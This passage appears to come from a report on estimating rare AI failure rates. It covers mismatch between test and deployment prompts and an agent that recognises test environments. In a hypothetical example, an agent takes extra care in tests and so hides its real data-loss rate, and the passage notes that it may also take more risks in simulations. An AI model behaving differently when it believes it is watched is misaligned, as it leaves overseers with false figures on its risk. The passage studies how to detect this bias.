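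A small mismatch between test and deployment prompts can cause large errors in forecasts of rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extreme values, if the deployment is large enough. In the password experiment, drawing test prompts only from the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the forecast's squared error. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest that a beta test could supply more realistic prompts, though it would not reflect later changes in how people use the model.

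An AI agent can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if the prompt exactly matches one from real use. Suppose the company's agent loses data in 0.1% of real runs, but in 90% of test runs it notices that the server is artificial and takes enough extra care to lose no data. If it behaves as usual in the other 10%, the measured rate will be 0.01%. Reweighting the situations can't correct this, and making dangerous situations common may make it worse, because a test full of mislabelled servers looks less like ordinary work.

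This also makes an improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a new version of the agent loses data in fewer tests than the old one, but also says more often that it is being tested. The new version may behave better in general, or only in tests. The company could repeat the tests and tell the agent that the server is real. If the loss rate then rises, the earlier figure was probably too low. If the rate stays the same, either the agent's belief about the server made no difference, or it didn't believe what it was told.

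A simulated test can also overestimate the failure rate, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid on a real system.

The company can check for either bias using the component errors, which are common enough to count in tests and in real use. Error A occurs in 5% of real runs, so 2,000 test runs should contain about 100 cases. If they contain only ten, the tests don't represent real use, and neither does any loss rate calculated from them. Even if they contain 100, the three errors may coincide more often in real use than in the tests.
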